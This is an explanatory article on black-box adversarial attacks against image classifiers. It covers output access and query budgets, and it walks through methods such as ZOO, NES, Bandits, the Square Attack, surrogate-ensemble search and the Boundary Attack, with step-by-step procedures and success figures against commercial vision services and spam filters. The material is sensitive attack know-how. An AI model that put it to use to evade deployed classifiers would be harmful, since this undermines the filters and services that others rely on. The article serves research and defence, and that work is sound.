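# Query budgets and output access in black-box attacks on machine learning models

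## What a black-box attacker can see and how often it can ask

In a black-box attack on a machine learning model, the attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone who uses a model through a website, an app or a paid programming interface (API) has this kind of access. Some attackers want to copy the model, which researchers call model extraction, or to find out what data it was trained on. Others want it to make mistakes, such as letting a spam message through or reading a stop sign as a yield sign. Image classifiers are the most widely studied targets, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on them.

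Output access and query budget describe what a black-box attacker has to work with. Output access is how much of the model's output the attacker sees, such as a full set of confidence scores or only the predicted class. A query is one input sent to the model and the output it returns, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker can make.

### One image and its output

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and the name of a class is its label. Most classifiers compute a number for every class, called a confidence score, and predict the class with the highest score. The scores are often probabilities that add up to one. An example in the documentation of Keras, a neural network library, runs a photograph of an elephant through ResNet50, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. ResNet50 gives 0.827 to "Indian elephant",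 0.112 to "tusker" and 0.061 to "African elephant". The scores for the other 997 classes add up to about 0.00014.

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. Here it would be a picture that anyone would still recognize as the same elephant but that ResNet50 labels as something else. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, say "school bus", which is strictly harder. In this case, an untargeted attack has to close a gap of 0.714 between the first label and the second, while a targeted one has to raise "school bus" to the top from a small fraction of that 0.00014.

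An untargeted attack can succeed without causing a meaningful error. An elephant labelled "tusker" counts as misclassified, although few people would call that an error. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* when they attacked Google's image-labelling service with a picture of a rifle, so they tried to push down every label related to guns, not just the first one.

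How slight the alteration must be is a matter of convention. The resized photograph is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. If $x$ is that list and $x_{adv}$ the altered one, the usual definition, as in Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, requires

$$\lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_p \le R,$$

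where $R$ is the perturbation limit and $p$ fixes the way of measuring distance. With $p = \infty$, no single number may change by more than $R$. With $p = 2$ the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, and with $p = 0$ to the count of altered entries. The limit is there to keep the true label the same, so that the elephant remains an elephant. A limit of 0.05 under $p = \infty$, on a scale from 0 to 1, allows each number to move by about 13 of the 255 steps of ordinary image brightness. Some attacks do without a fixed limit and make the change as small as they can before the queries run out.

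A success rate therefore means little without the perturbation limit, the attacker's goal and the query budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a successful attack as one that finds an adversarial example within the perturbation limit in at most $n$ queries, where $n$ is the query budget.

### Four levels of output access

The same query about the elephant can return very different amounts of information, depending on what the service chooses to pass on.

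| Output access | What the attacker receives for the elephant |
|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 numbers: 0.827, 0.112, 0.061 and 997 very small ones |
| Top-k scores, with k = 3 | Indian elephant 0.827, tusker 0.112, African elephant 0.061 |
| Ranked labels, with k = 3 | Indian elephant, tusker, African elephant |
| One label | Indian elephant |

Suppose the attacker changes a few pixels, and the score for "Indian elephant" falls from 0.827 to 0.820 while "tusker" gains the difference. An attacker who sees scores, whether all of them or only the top three, can tell from that one query that the change helped. An attacker who sees only the ranked list or the single label gets the same output as before. The single label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, which separates inputs that the model labels differently. The ranked list is a little more sensitive because it can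 also change when two lower-ranked labels swap places.

In a targeted attack, an attacker who sees only the top three scores can't tell whether the score for "school bus" is rising near the original photograph, because that label is not among the three. The attack has to start elsewhere, for instance from a photograph of a bus that the attacker gradually blends into the elephant.

A score-based attack uses the model's confidence scores. A label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, uses only the predicted label. Top-k access gives the attacker the scores of only the k highest-ranked labels. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), however, uses "top-K" to describe the attacker's goal, which is to put K chosen labels in the first K places. Its attack uses the probabilities of all the classes to do this.

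### Why the query budget is a separate measure

The amount of output an attacker sees does not determine how many queries they can make. Javeri and colleagues specify the two separately, with a budget $Q$ that bounds the queries and either scores or a label returned for each query. All the combinations are plausible. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) mention a model that runs inside a secure enclave on the attacker's own hardware. The enclave hides the parameters but doesn't limit queries, and the model may return every score. Someone who has taken a self-driving car apart can also give its vision system unlimited inputs, but may see only what the car decides. A paid API can return detailed scores and charge for each query. A spammer who tests messages against a mail filter learns one bit per message and may attract attention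 by sending too many.

In practice, an attacker who learns less from each query usually needs more queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example from model extraction. A logistic regression on $d$ input features has $d + 1$ unknown parameters, the weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$, and its confidence score is $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x+\beta)})$. Each score gives the attacker one equation in those unknowns, so $d + 1$ random queries are very probably enough to solve for all of them. A label alone gives no such equation, and against multiclass regressions and neural networks, the paper's label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as its equation-solving attacks.

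Transfer attacks need few or no queries to the target. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model that runs on the attacker's own machine and whose parameters are visible, and then tries it on the target. This works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite an earlier transfer attack on the image service Clarifai that needed no queries to the target, but only 18% of its targeted examples transferred. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates in an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision and changed the top label on 91% of 100 test images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because an untargeted attack only has to cause any wrong label, which is easier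 than causing a chosen one. Transfer attacks reduce the number of queries, but they require surrogates that resemble the target.

### How the split arose

Counting queries predates the work on deep neural networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who has one message that a filter blocks and one that it lets through, and who can send test messages to see which get past. The spammer wants a message that passes and differs as little as possible from the ideal sales pitch. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker could find such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the problem's description.

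For linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold, they proved that an attacker can get within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the lowest possible cost when the features are continuous. With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, the guarantee is a factor of two, provided that every change costs the same.

They then tried the second method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the spammer's word list, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. These figures exclude runs that could not start because the algorithm found no feature that changed the filter's verdict, which happened in 16.3% of runs for one type of filter and 27.6% for the other. Today this would be called a label-only attack, with a query count and a perturbation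 size measured in words changed.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, extended label-only attacks to deep networks. They had the target label synthetic images, trained a surrogate on the answers, and built adversarial examples on the surrogate. They started with 100 hand-drawn digits and doubled the set six times, to 6,400 training images. Up to 78.72% of the examples made on this surrogate fooled a classifier at the company MetaMind. Starting with 150 digits from a standard test set instead raised the figure to 84.24%. A transfer attack can therefore involve thousands of queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then produce any number of examples. Papernot and colleagues used labels because they thought attackers more often have labels than probabilities, and they noted that labels carry less information.

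The name "decision-based" dates from December 2017. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted existing attacks into gradient-based (which need the model's internals), score-based and transfer-based, and added a group that uses only the model's final decision. They thought this group deserved separate study because deployed systems seldom reveal scores. They also expected these attacks to withstand simple defences that spoil gradients or scores, and the attacks need neither a surrogate model nor training data. They did not classify attacks by the number of queries.

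Ilyas and colleagues listed a limited number of queries and a partial view of the output as separate constraints in the first version of their work, which appeared the same month. In their 2018 paper, they defined a setting for each constraint and added a third in which the model returns no scores. The table gives the three settings with the results of their targeted attacks on InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier, at a perturbation limit of 0.05.

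| Setting | What the attacker gets | Example service | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All class probabilities, for a limited number of queries | Clarifai's detector of unsafe images | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | Scores of the top k classes only | Google Cloud Vision | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | A ranked list of k labels without scores | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million |

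The second and third rows use k = 1. The third row is based on 100 images, and the others on 1,000. In the first setting, the query limit can come from time or money. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400 at that rate. In the experiment itself, Ilyas and colleagues set a loose cap of a million queries and counted how many the attack used.

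The first of these settings restricts the number of queries and the other two restrict the output. A real attacker may well face both restrictions at once. The label-only attack took more than 200 times as many queries as the attack with all the scores, so a budget that is ample for the attack with scores can be far too small for the label-only attack. This label-only setting is also broader than usual because it includes ranked lists of k labels. The single label used by Brendel and colleagues is the case k = 1.

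The US standards agency NIST (2025) has since adopted this division by output, naming score-based and decision-based attacks as the two main classes of black-box evasion and treating transfer separately. It mistakenly describes the queries used to train Papernot's surrogates as score-based, although that attacker saw only labels.

### Where the published attacks fall

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023, 102 of them from major security and machine learning conferences, and sorted them by what each assumes about the attacker. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

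- whether the attacker can query the target interactively before sending the final input;
- what the API returns, which may be one label, the top-k scores or all the scores;
- how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the data that trained the target;
- whether there is enough of that data to train a useful model.

In this scheme, transfer attacks are the ones without interactive access. The two questions about data matter because data can replace queries. Someone with a large collection of ImageNet photographs can train a model similar to ResNet50 and use it to look for weak spots in the elephant image without querying the target, while someone with no data has to query the target. The scheme records whether an attacker can query but not how many queries the attack needs, so it puts an attack that needs ten queries in the same category as one that needs ten million.

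Crossing these dimensions gives a grid of 24 cells, 12 of which are empty. No attack in the survey assumes plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although an attacker could easily collect such data from the internet. Only one surveyed attack, the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for top-k scores, even though Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed API.

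To test whether the gap was due only to neglect, they adapted the Square Attack, a strong score-based method, to a target that reveals only the top label and its score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, it clearly beat the older top-k attack but did worse than SignFlip, which sees no scores at all. An attacker can always ignore the score, so top-k access cannot be weaker than label-only access, and the shortfall must come from the algorithms. A published query count is therefore evidence of how many queries the best known attack needs at a given level of access, which may be well above the minimum possible with that access.

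## Attacks that use confidence scores

Confidence scores respond to small changes in an image, so an attacker can use them to work out which changes help the attack most. The gradient of a score is the set of rates at which it changes with each input value. Small changes to the input in the direction of the gradient raise the score fastest, and those in the opposite direction lower it fastest. A white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, can compute the gradient exactly in one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker has to estimate it from queries or use a method that doesn't need it.

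### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

The attacker first needs a single number that measures how far the attack is from success. For untargeted attacks, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used in essence

$$F(x) = \log p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} \log p_j(x),$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$ and $y$ is the original label. For the elephant, $F = \log 0.827 - \log 0.112 \approx 2.0$, and the attack succeeds when $F$ drops below zero. A targeted attack uses the gap between the highest other score and the score of the target label. The logarithm helps because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, which would otherwise swamp the changes in the rest.

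The name ZOO stands for zeroth order optimization, meaning optimization that uses only a function's values. To find the slope for one input value, the attacker raises that value a little, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value, and $h$ is a small step, 0.0001 in ZOO. This is the finite difference method, and it takes two queries per value. The ImageNet classifier InceptionV3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so one full estimate takes 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, that takes about an hour and a half, and an attack can need hundreds of these estimates. A one-sided version, which compares each changed image with the unchanged one, still takes 268,204 queries.

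ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient in each round. It picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and changes only those values. Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of values to search by looking for a pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and enlarging it to the image's size. For difficult images, the attack gradually switches to finer patterns and concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far.

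With the small pattern alone, ZOO fooled InceptionV3 on 88.9% of 150 images. It was limited to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image, fewer than a single full gradient estimate requires. Its changes to the images were about three times as large, in Euclidean length, as those of a strong white-box attack.

Chen and colleagues then took an image on which this had failed, a bagel that the model recognized with 97% confidence, and set "grand piano" as the target. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual move to finer patterns, it did not succeed in 20,000 rounds. The attack only requires the target to outrank every other label, and "grand piano" ranked first with a score of just over 0.6%. An application that ignores labels below some minimum confidence would have discarded that label.

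### A few random directions

Ilyas and colleagues cut the number of queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimizing a function without its gradient. Let $\delta$ be a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each input value. NES works with the average of $F$ over noisy copies of the image, $x + \sigma\delta$, where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The gradient of this average is

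$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[F(x + \sigma\delta)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, F(x + \sigma\delta)].$$

The right-hand side contains only values of $F$, so an attacker can estimate it from queries. Ilyas and colleagues draw $n/2$ random directions and try each one together with its opposite:

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n/2} \left[F(x + \sigma\delta_i) - F(x - \sigma\delta_i)\right]\delta_i.$$

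Each pair measures the slope along one direction, and the sum weights each direction by its slope. Pairing reduces noise because anything the two values of $F$ share cancels out. With $n = 50$, as in the paper's experiments, one estimate takes 50 queries and covers 25 directions.

The attack then updates the image:

$$x_t = \Pi\left(x_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\right).$$

Each step moves every value up or down by the step size $\eta$, here 0.01, depending only on the sign of its estimated slope. The projection $\Pi$ then brings back any value that has moved further from the original than the perturbation limit allows. This is projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, with an estimate in place of the true gradient. The median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack on InceptionV3 corresponds to about 230 such steps, and is about 2% of the queries needed for one full two-sided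 estimate. Ilyas and colleagues report that their attack uses two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. They did not compare it with ZOO directly, because ZOO measures perturbations by Euclidean length and runs for a fixed number of rounds.

Twenty-five directions reveal very little about a gradient with 268,203 components. A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) makes it possible to say how little. For $q$ random directions of equal length in $D$ dimensions, the estimate captures on average a share of

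$$\frac{q}{D + q - 1}$$

of the gradient's squared length, even after the best possible rescaling. For $q = 25$ this is less than 0.01%. With as many random directions as there are input values, the share would still be only about half, because random directions overlap. Changing one value at a time has no such overlap, so it recovers the whole gradient, but only at full cost.

Such a poor estimate is still useful because an attack only needs a direction that makes progress. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurate the gradient has to be. They set a random 20% of its signs correctly and chose the rest by coin toss, so about 60% were right overall. A single step of 0.05 in the resulting direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. A modest surplus of correct signs can be enough because the tiny effects of many pixels add up.

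An NES estimate from 25 directions gets only slightly more than half the signs right, so one step is not enough. Each step draws new directions, so over many steps the random errors partly cancel while the small correct part accumulates. The attack needs more steps than a white-box attack because most of each step is wasted. Using more queries per step gives better directions but allows fewer steps, since a budget of $L$ queries allows $L/n$ steps of $n$ queries each.

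### Reusing what earlier queries found

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best available estimator when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the gradient. Reducing the number of queries further therefore requires prior knowledge, and the paper identifies two kinds. Gradients at successive steps of an attack point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value for a square tile of pixels.

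NES uses neither fact and starts from nothing at every step. The alternative in the paper, known as Bandits after a type of optimization problem in which one sees only the result of the choice one made, keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. Each round works as follows:

1. The attack moves the image a short way along $v$.
2. It draws a random direction $u$ and makes two queries, with the image shifted slightly along $v + \delta u$ and along $v - \delta u$, where $\delta$ is now a small number.
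3. It adjusts $v$ towards whichever version does more to mislead the model, and carries it over to the next round.

Each update to the guess therefore takes two queries, while each NES estimate takes 50. The attack stores $v$ at a lower resolution to use the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods in untargeted attacks on InceptionV3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. NES failed on 22.2% of the images and needed an average of 1,735 queries on the rest. Bandits with both kinds of prior knowledge failed on 4.6% and needed an average of 1,117 queries on the rest. These averages understate the improvement because Bandits also succeeded on hard images where NES failed, which raised its average. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits needed only 703 queries on average. When Bandits used only the similarity between steps, it averaged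 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES, although its failure rate was lower by almost half.

### Random search without gradients

The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, tries a change and keeps it if the score moves the right way, without estimating slopes. When there is a limit on how much each value can change, successful perturbations usually push nearly every value to that limit, up or down. The attack uses this pattern to reduce the search to one binary choice per value.

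The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in each of which every colour channel goes up or down by the full limit at random. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the whole square to the upper or the lower limit.
2. It queries the model with the new image.
3. It keeps the square if the gap between the original label's score and the highest other score has shrunk, and otherwise discards it.

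The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels in the elephant photograph, and later squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Each attempt takes one query.

Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small square filters across the image, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square block completely fills the most filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack's design choices on a ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour channel within each square reduced it to 73. Without the stripes at the start, the average rose to 91 and the median rose from 11 to 26.

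The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell shows average queries, median queries and failure rate. SignHunter, the closest competitor, estimates only the sign of each slope, in blocks that it gradually refines.

| Attack | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 / 218 / 3.4% | 727 / 136 / 1.4% | 394 / 36 / 2.0% |
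| SignHunter | 471 / 95 / 1.0% | 129 / 39 / 0.1% | 95 / 43 / 0.3% |
| Square Attack | 197 / 24 / 0.3% | 73 / 11 / 0.0% | 31 / 1 / 0.0% |

A median of one query on VGG-16 means that the random stripes fooled the model on at least half of the images before any search began. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few difficult images account for most of the queries. Bandits averaged 957 queries on InceptionV3 in this test and 1,117 in the earlier one, so small differences between papers mean little.

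The advantage is smaller when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under that limit, the Square Attack needed 1,100 queries on average against InceptionV3 and failed on 7.1% of the images. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks, where far fewer changes help. The Square Attack also always uses the full perturbation limit. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that a gradient-estimating method made smaller changes than the Square Attack on all three datasets tested, with 100 images from each, but succeeded less often on ImageNet.

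### Surrogate models that suggest directions

An attacker who has a surrogate model can compute its exact gradient without sending the target any queries. The surrogate's gradient differs from the target's, but it may be a much better guide than a random direction. Cheng and colleagues built their attack, P-RGF, on this idea. It draws random directions that lean towards the surrogate's gradient $v$:

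$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r_i,$$

where $v$ has length one and $r_i$ is a random direction of length one at right angles to it. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses nothing else.

The best weight $\lambda$ depends on $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attacker can't compute $\alpha$ but can estimate it with one query along $v$ and ten in random directions, which are used to gauge the length of the target's gradient. If $\alpha^2$ is at least $(2q-1)/(D+2q-2)$, the best weight is 1, and the attack follows the surrogate without using any of its $q$ queries on random directions. For an InceptionV3 image and the $q = 50$ used in the experiments, this happens once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.02. At that similarity the two gradients are still almost at right angles, but an estimate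 from 50 random directions is even less aligned with the target's gradient.

Cheng and colleagues made untargeted attacks under a Euclidean limit, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Against ResNet-50, NES needed 969 queries on average, Bandits 512 and P-RGF 265. Adding the similarity of neighbouring pixels reduced P-RGF's average to 232. Against InceptionV3, the averages were 1,718, 874, 745 and 649, in the same order. The surrogate helped more against ResNet-50, which has a similar design, than against InceptionV3. It helped most at the start of an attack and became less accurate as the image moved away from the original.

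Later methods used surrogates to shrink the attacker's search space. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on surrogates and searches over the generator's low-dimensional input. GFCS, from *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022), tests directions taken from the surrogates' gradients and turns to more varied directions when those fail. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* shrinks the search space further with BASES, which searches over only 20 numbers, one weight for each of 20 surrogates.

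BASES first makes an image that fools the surrogates, all weighted equally, and sends it to the target. If that fails, it makes two new images, one with more weight on a given surrogate and one with less, and queries the target with both. It keeps the weights that brought the target closer to the wrong label and moves on to the next surrogate. Each cell of the table gives the average number of queries and the success rate that the paper reports for targeted attacks with at most 500 queries and image changes of at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

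| Method | Numbers to search over | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92 / 89.2% | 70 / 90.5% | 100 / 85.1% |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 101 / 89.1% | 76 / 95.2% | 86 / 92.9% |
| BASES | 20 | 3.0 / 95.9% | 1.8 / 99.4% | 1.8 / 99.7% |

Much of this success comes from transfer rather than from the target's scores. Against VGG-19, the first image already worked in 54% of cases, and feedback from up to 50 queries raised this to 96%. The conditions also favoured transfer, because the surrogates and targets had all learned from ImageNet and the surrogates included close relatives of each target, such as VGG-16 for VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 for DenseNet-121. In a related test that replayed stored images against targets that returned only labels, BASES fooled nearly all the convolutional networks but succeeded only 63% of the time against a large vision transformer,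 which has a very different design. The query count also leaves out local computing, which took about 18 seconds per query with 20 surrogates.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on 29 query attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that surrogate-assisted methods were the most efficient of the score-based ones. The best of them was MCG, which trains a generator on several surrogates so that it can adapt to a new target with few queries (*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, 2026). ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier to attack than newer designs such as ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and images far from the decision boundary took more queries.

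*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports one of the best recent results against a transformer. Its method, which trains on surrogates beforehand, succeeded in 64.05% of targeted attacks on DeiT-Base, with an average of 60.26 queries. Competing methods either succeeded less than 42% of the time or needed more queries. BASES had reported higher success with fewer queries three years earlier, but its targets closely resembled its surrogates, so the two results are not directly comparable. Another method, *GreedyPixel* (2025), uses a surrogate only to decide which pixels to try first. This takes fewer queries than trying pixels in random order, and ranking them by the target's own gradient takes fewer still.

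*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reports the best recent results among attacks without a surrogate. Its attack, RIBA, trains a very small network during the attack to predict how well a perturbation will work. RIBA then uses this predictor to improve its next attempt, making 120 updates for every query to the target. On 9,498 small images from CIFAR-10, it fooled a ResNet-18 every time, with an average of 107 queries and a median of 50. The Square Attack also succeeded every time but needed more queries, with an average of 147 and a median of 67.

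RIBA, by Krone and colleagues, searches over a pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers and enlarges it, as ZOO did in 2017. On ImageNet, RIBA's median query count against ViT-B/16 was 22.5% lower than the best competing result, but its average was slightly higher than the best.

Progress on attacks without surrogate models has slowed. The average number of queries needed against InceptionV3 fell from 1,735 in tests of NES in 2018 to 197 in tests of the Square Attack in 2019, and the failure rate also fell. In the seven years since, the best improvement over the Square Attack has been about a quarter. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence that distorts the scores, states that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries per example, while label-only attacks need thousands.

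NES is still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a toy experiment that combines NES, at eight queries per step, with a diffusion model, which builds a sample gradually from noise. The combination fooled the target in only 10 of 100 runs because each step of the diffusion model pulled the sample back towards its original class.

### When the target label's score is hidden

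All of these attacks assume that the attacker can see the scores they are trying to change. Top-k access is usually enough for an untargeted attack, because the original label starts in first place, where its score is visible, and the attack succeeds as soon as the label loses that place. In a targeted attack that starts from the elephant, however, the score for "school bus" is hidden, so NES cannot use it to estimate a gradient.

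The partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues therefore starts from a photograph of a school bus and keeps that label visible while it turns the photograph into the elephant:

1. Take the bus photograph and clip it so that no value is more than 0.5 away from the corresponding value in the elephant photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Use NES to estimate how to raise the score for "school bus".
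3. Take a step in that direction, clip the result to the current distance limit, and check that "school bus" is still among the top k labels. If it isn't, try shorter steps.
4. If a step works, tighten the limit by 0.001 and go back to the second step. If even the shortest step loses the label, keep the previous image, loosen the limit again, and tighten it by half as much from then on.
5. Stop when the limit has come down to 0.05 and "school bus" is in first place.

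By then no value differs from the elephant photograph by more than 0.05, so a person sees an elephant, but the model returns "school bus". With k = 1, the label has to stay in first place throughout, so every image along the way already fools the model and the attack only has to make it look like the elephant. A larger k gives the attack more room, since the label can drop to a lower place and climb back later.

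The gradual tightening takes up much of the budget. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions, which at 50 queries per gradient estimate requires 22,500 queries if every reduction succeeds the first time. The median with k = 1 was 49,624 queries, so checks, shorter steps and retreats accounted for more than half of the total.

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues only needs scores that rise and fall with the model's confidence, not true probabilities, so they could use it on Google Cloud Vision, whose scores do not add up to one. The label-only attack by Brendel and colleagues also starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, but without scores it cannot measure how close the image is to losing the wrong label.

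## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Methods built for scores get no information from a label that stays the same. If ZOO received only labels, each pair of its queries about the elephant photograph would return "Indian elephant" twice, so every estimated slope would be zero. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe the attacker's objective in this setting as a step function that jumps at the decision boundary and is flat on both sides, where an optimizer has no slope to follow.

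The label becomes informative close to the decision boundary. A small step in a random direction from a point on the boundary is about as likely to change the label as to leave it alone, and the attacker learns from the result which side of the boundary that direction leads to. Because the two outcomes are about equally likely, the query yields about one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. Most label-only attacks therefore find the boundary first and spend their remaining queries near it.

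### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and makes it look more and more like the original. It works as follows:

1. Find a starting image. For an untargeted attack on the elephant, random noise will do, with every value drawn evenly from 0 to 255. If the model happens to label the noise "Indian elephant", draw again. For a targeted attack, start with a photograph of the target class, such as a school bus.
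2. Take a random step sideways. Draw random noise, scale it to a small fraction $\delta$ of the current distance from the original, and adjust the result so that this distance stays the same.
3. Take a step towards the original that shortens the distance by a small fraction $\epsilon$.
4. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, or still "school bus" in a targeted attack, keep the new image. Otherwise reject it and return to the previous one.
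5. Adjust the two step sizes and repeat from the second step.

The attack adjusts its step sizes according to how often the steps succeed. To set the sideways step size $\delta$, it also queries the model after the sideways step alone. If the boundary is nearly flat over that step, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. A much lower share means the boundary curves within the step, so the attack reduces $\delta$. If the share is about half or more, it increases $\delta$. It adjusts $\epsilon$ in the same way, using the success rate of the step towards the original. As the image approaches the original, $\epsilon$ has to shrink, and the attack has converged when $\epsilon$ is close to zero.

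The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, across 20 images, to converge fully against a ResNet-50. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. The Boundary Attack's changes were about as small as those found by white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median change was slightly larger than DeepFool's and smaller than that of the attack by Carlini and Wagner, a standard white-box method.

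The attack uses most of its 1.2 million calls to shrink a change that people can already hardly see. The distance to the original falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because each successful step removes a smaller fraction of what remains. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 calls, the picture was clearly a cat with no trace of the dog, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian. An attacker who only wants to deceive a person could stop there, with less than 1% of the calls that full convergence took on average in the untargeted tests.

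The attack's result depends little on its starting point. Ten runs on the same image from different starting points ended in essentially two solutions, at similar distances from the original image. The attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that hides their gradients.

Brendel and colleagues then attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the predicted name. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few of the image changes were as small as before, but most had a mean squared error several orders of magnitude larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

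### Estimating a score from noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues took a different approach and rebuilt a score from labels. An image that lies well inside the region of a label keeps that label when someone adds random noise, while an image close to the edge often loses it. The share of noisy copies that keep the label can therefore stand in for the model's confidence. For a ranked list of $k$ labels, the definition is

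$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x + \mu\delta_i), \qquad R(x) = k - \mathrm{rank}(y_{adv} \mid x).$$

Here $y_{adv}$ is the target label, each $\delta_i$ is a list of random numbers between −1 and 1, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the noise. With $k = 3$, a copy gets 2 points if "school bus" ranks first, 1 if it ranks second and 0 if it ranks third. When the model returns a single label, the score is the share of copies labeled "school bus".

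The attack then runs as it did with top-k scores, using the proxy score in place of the real one. The noise has to be strong enough to push some copies across the decision boundary. If every copy keeps the same label, the proxy score is flat, just like the label.

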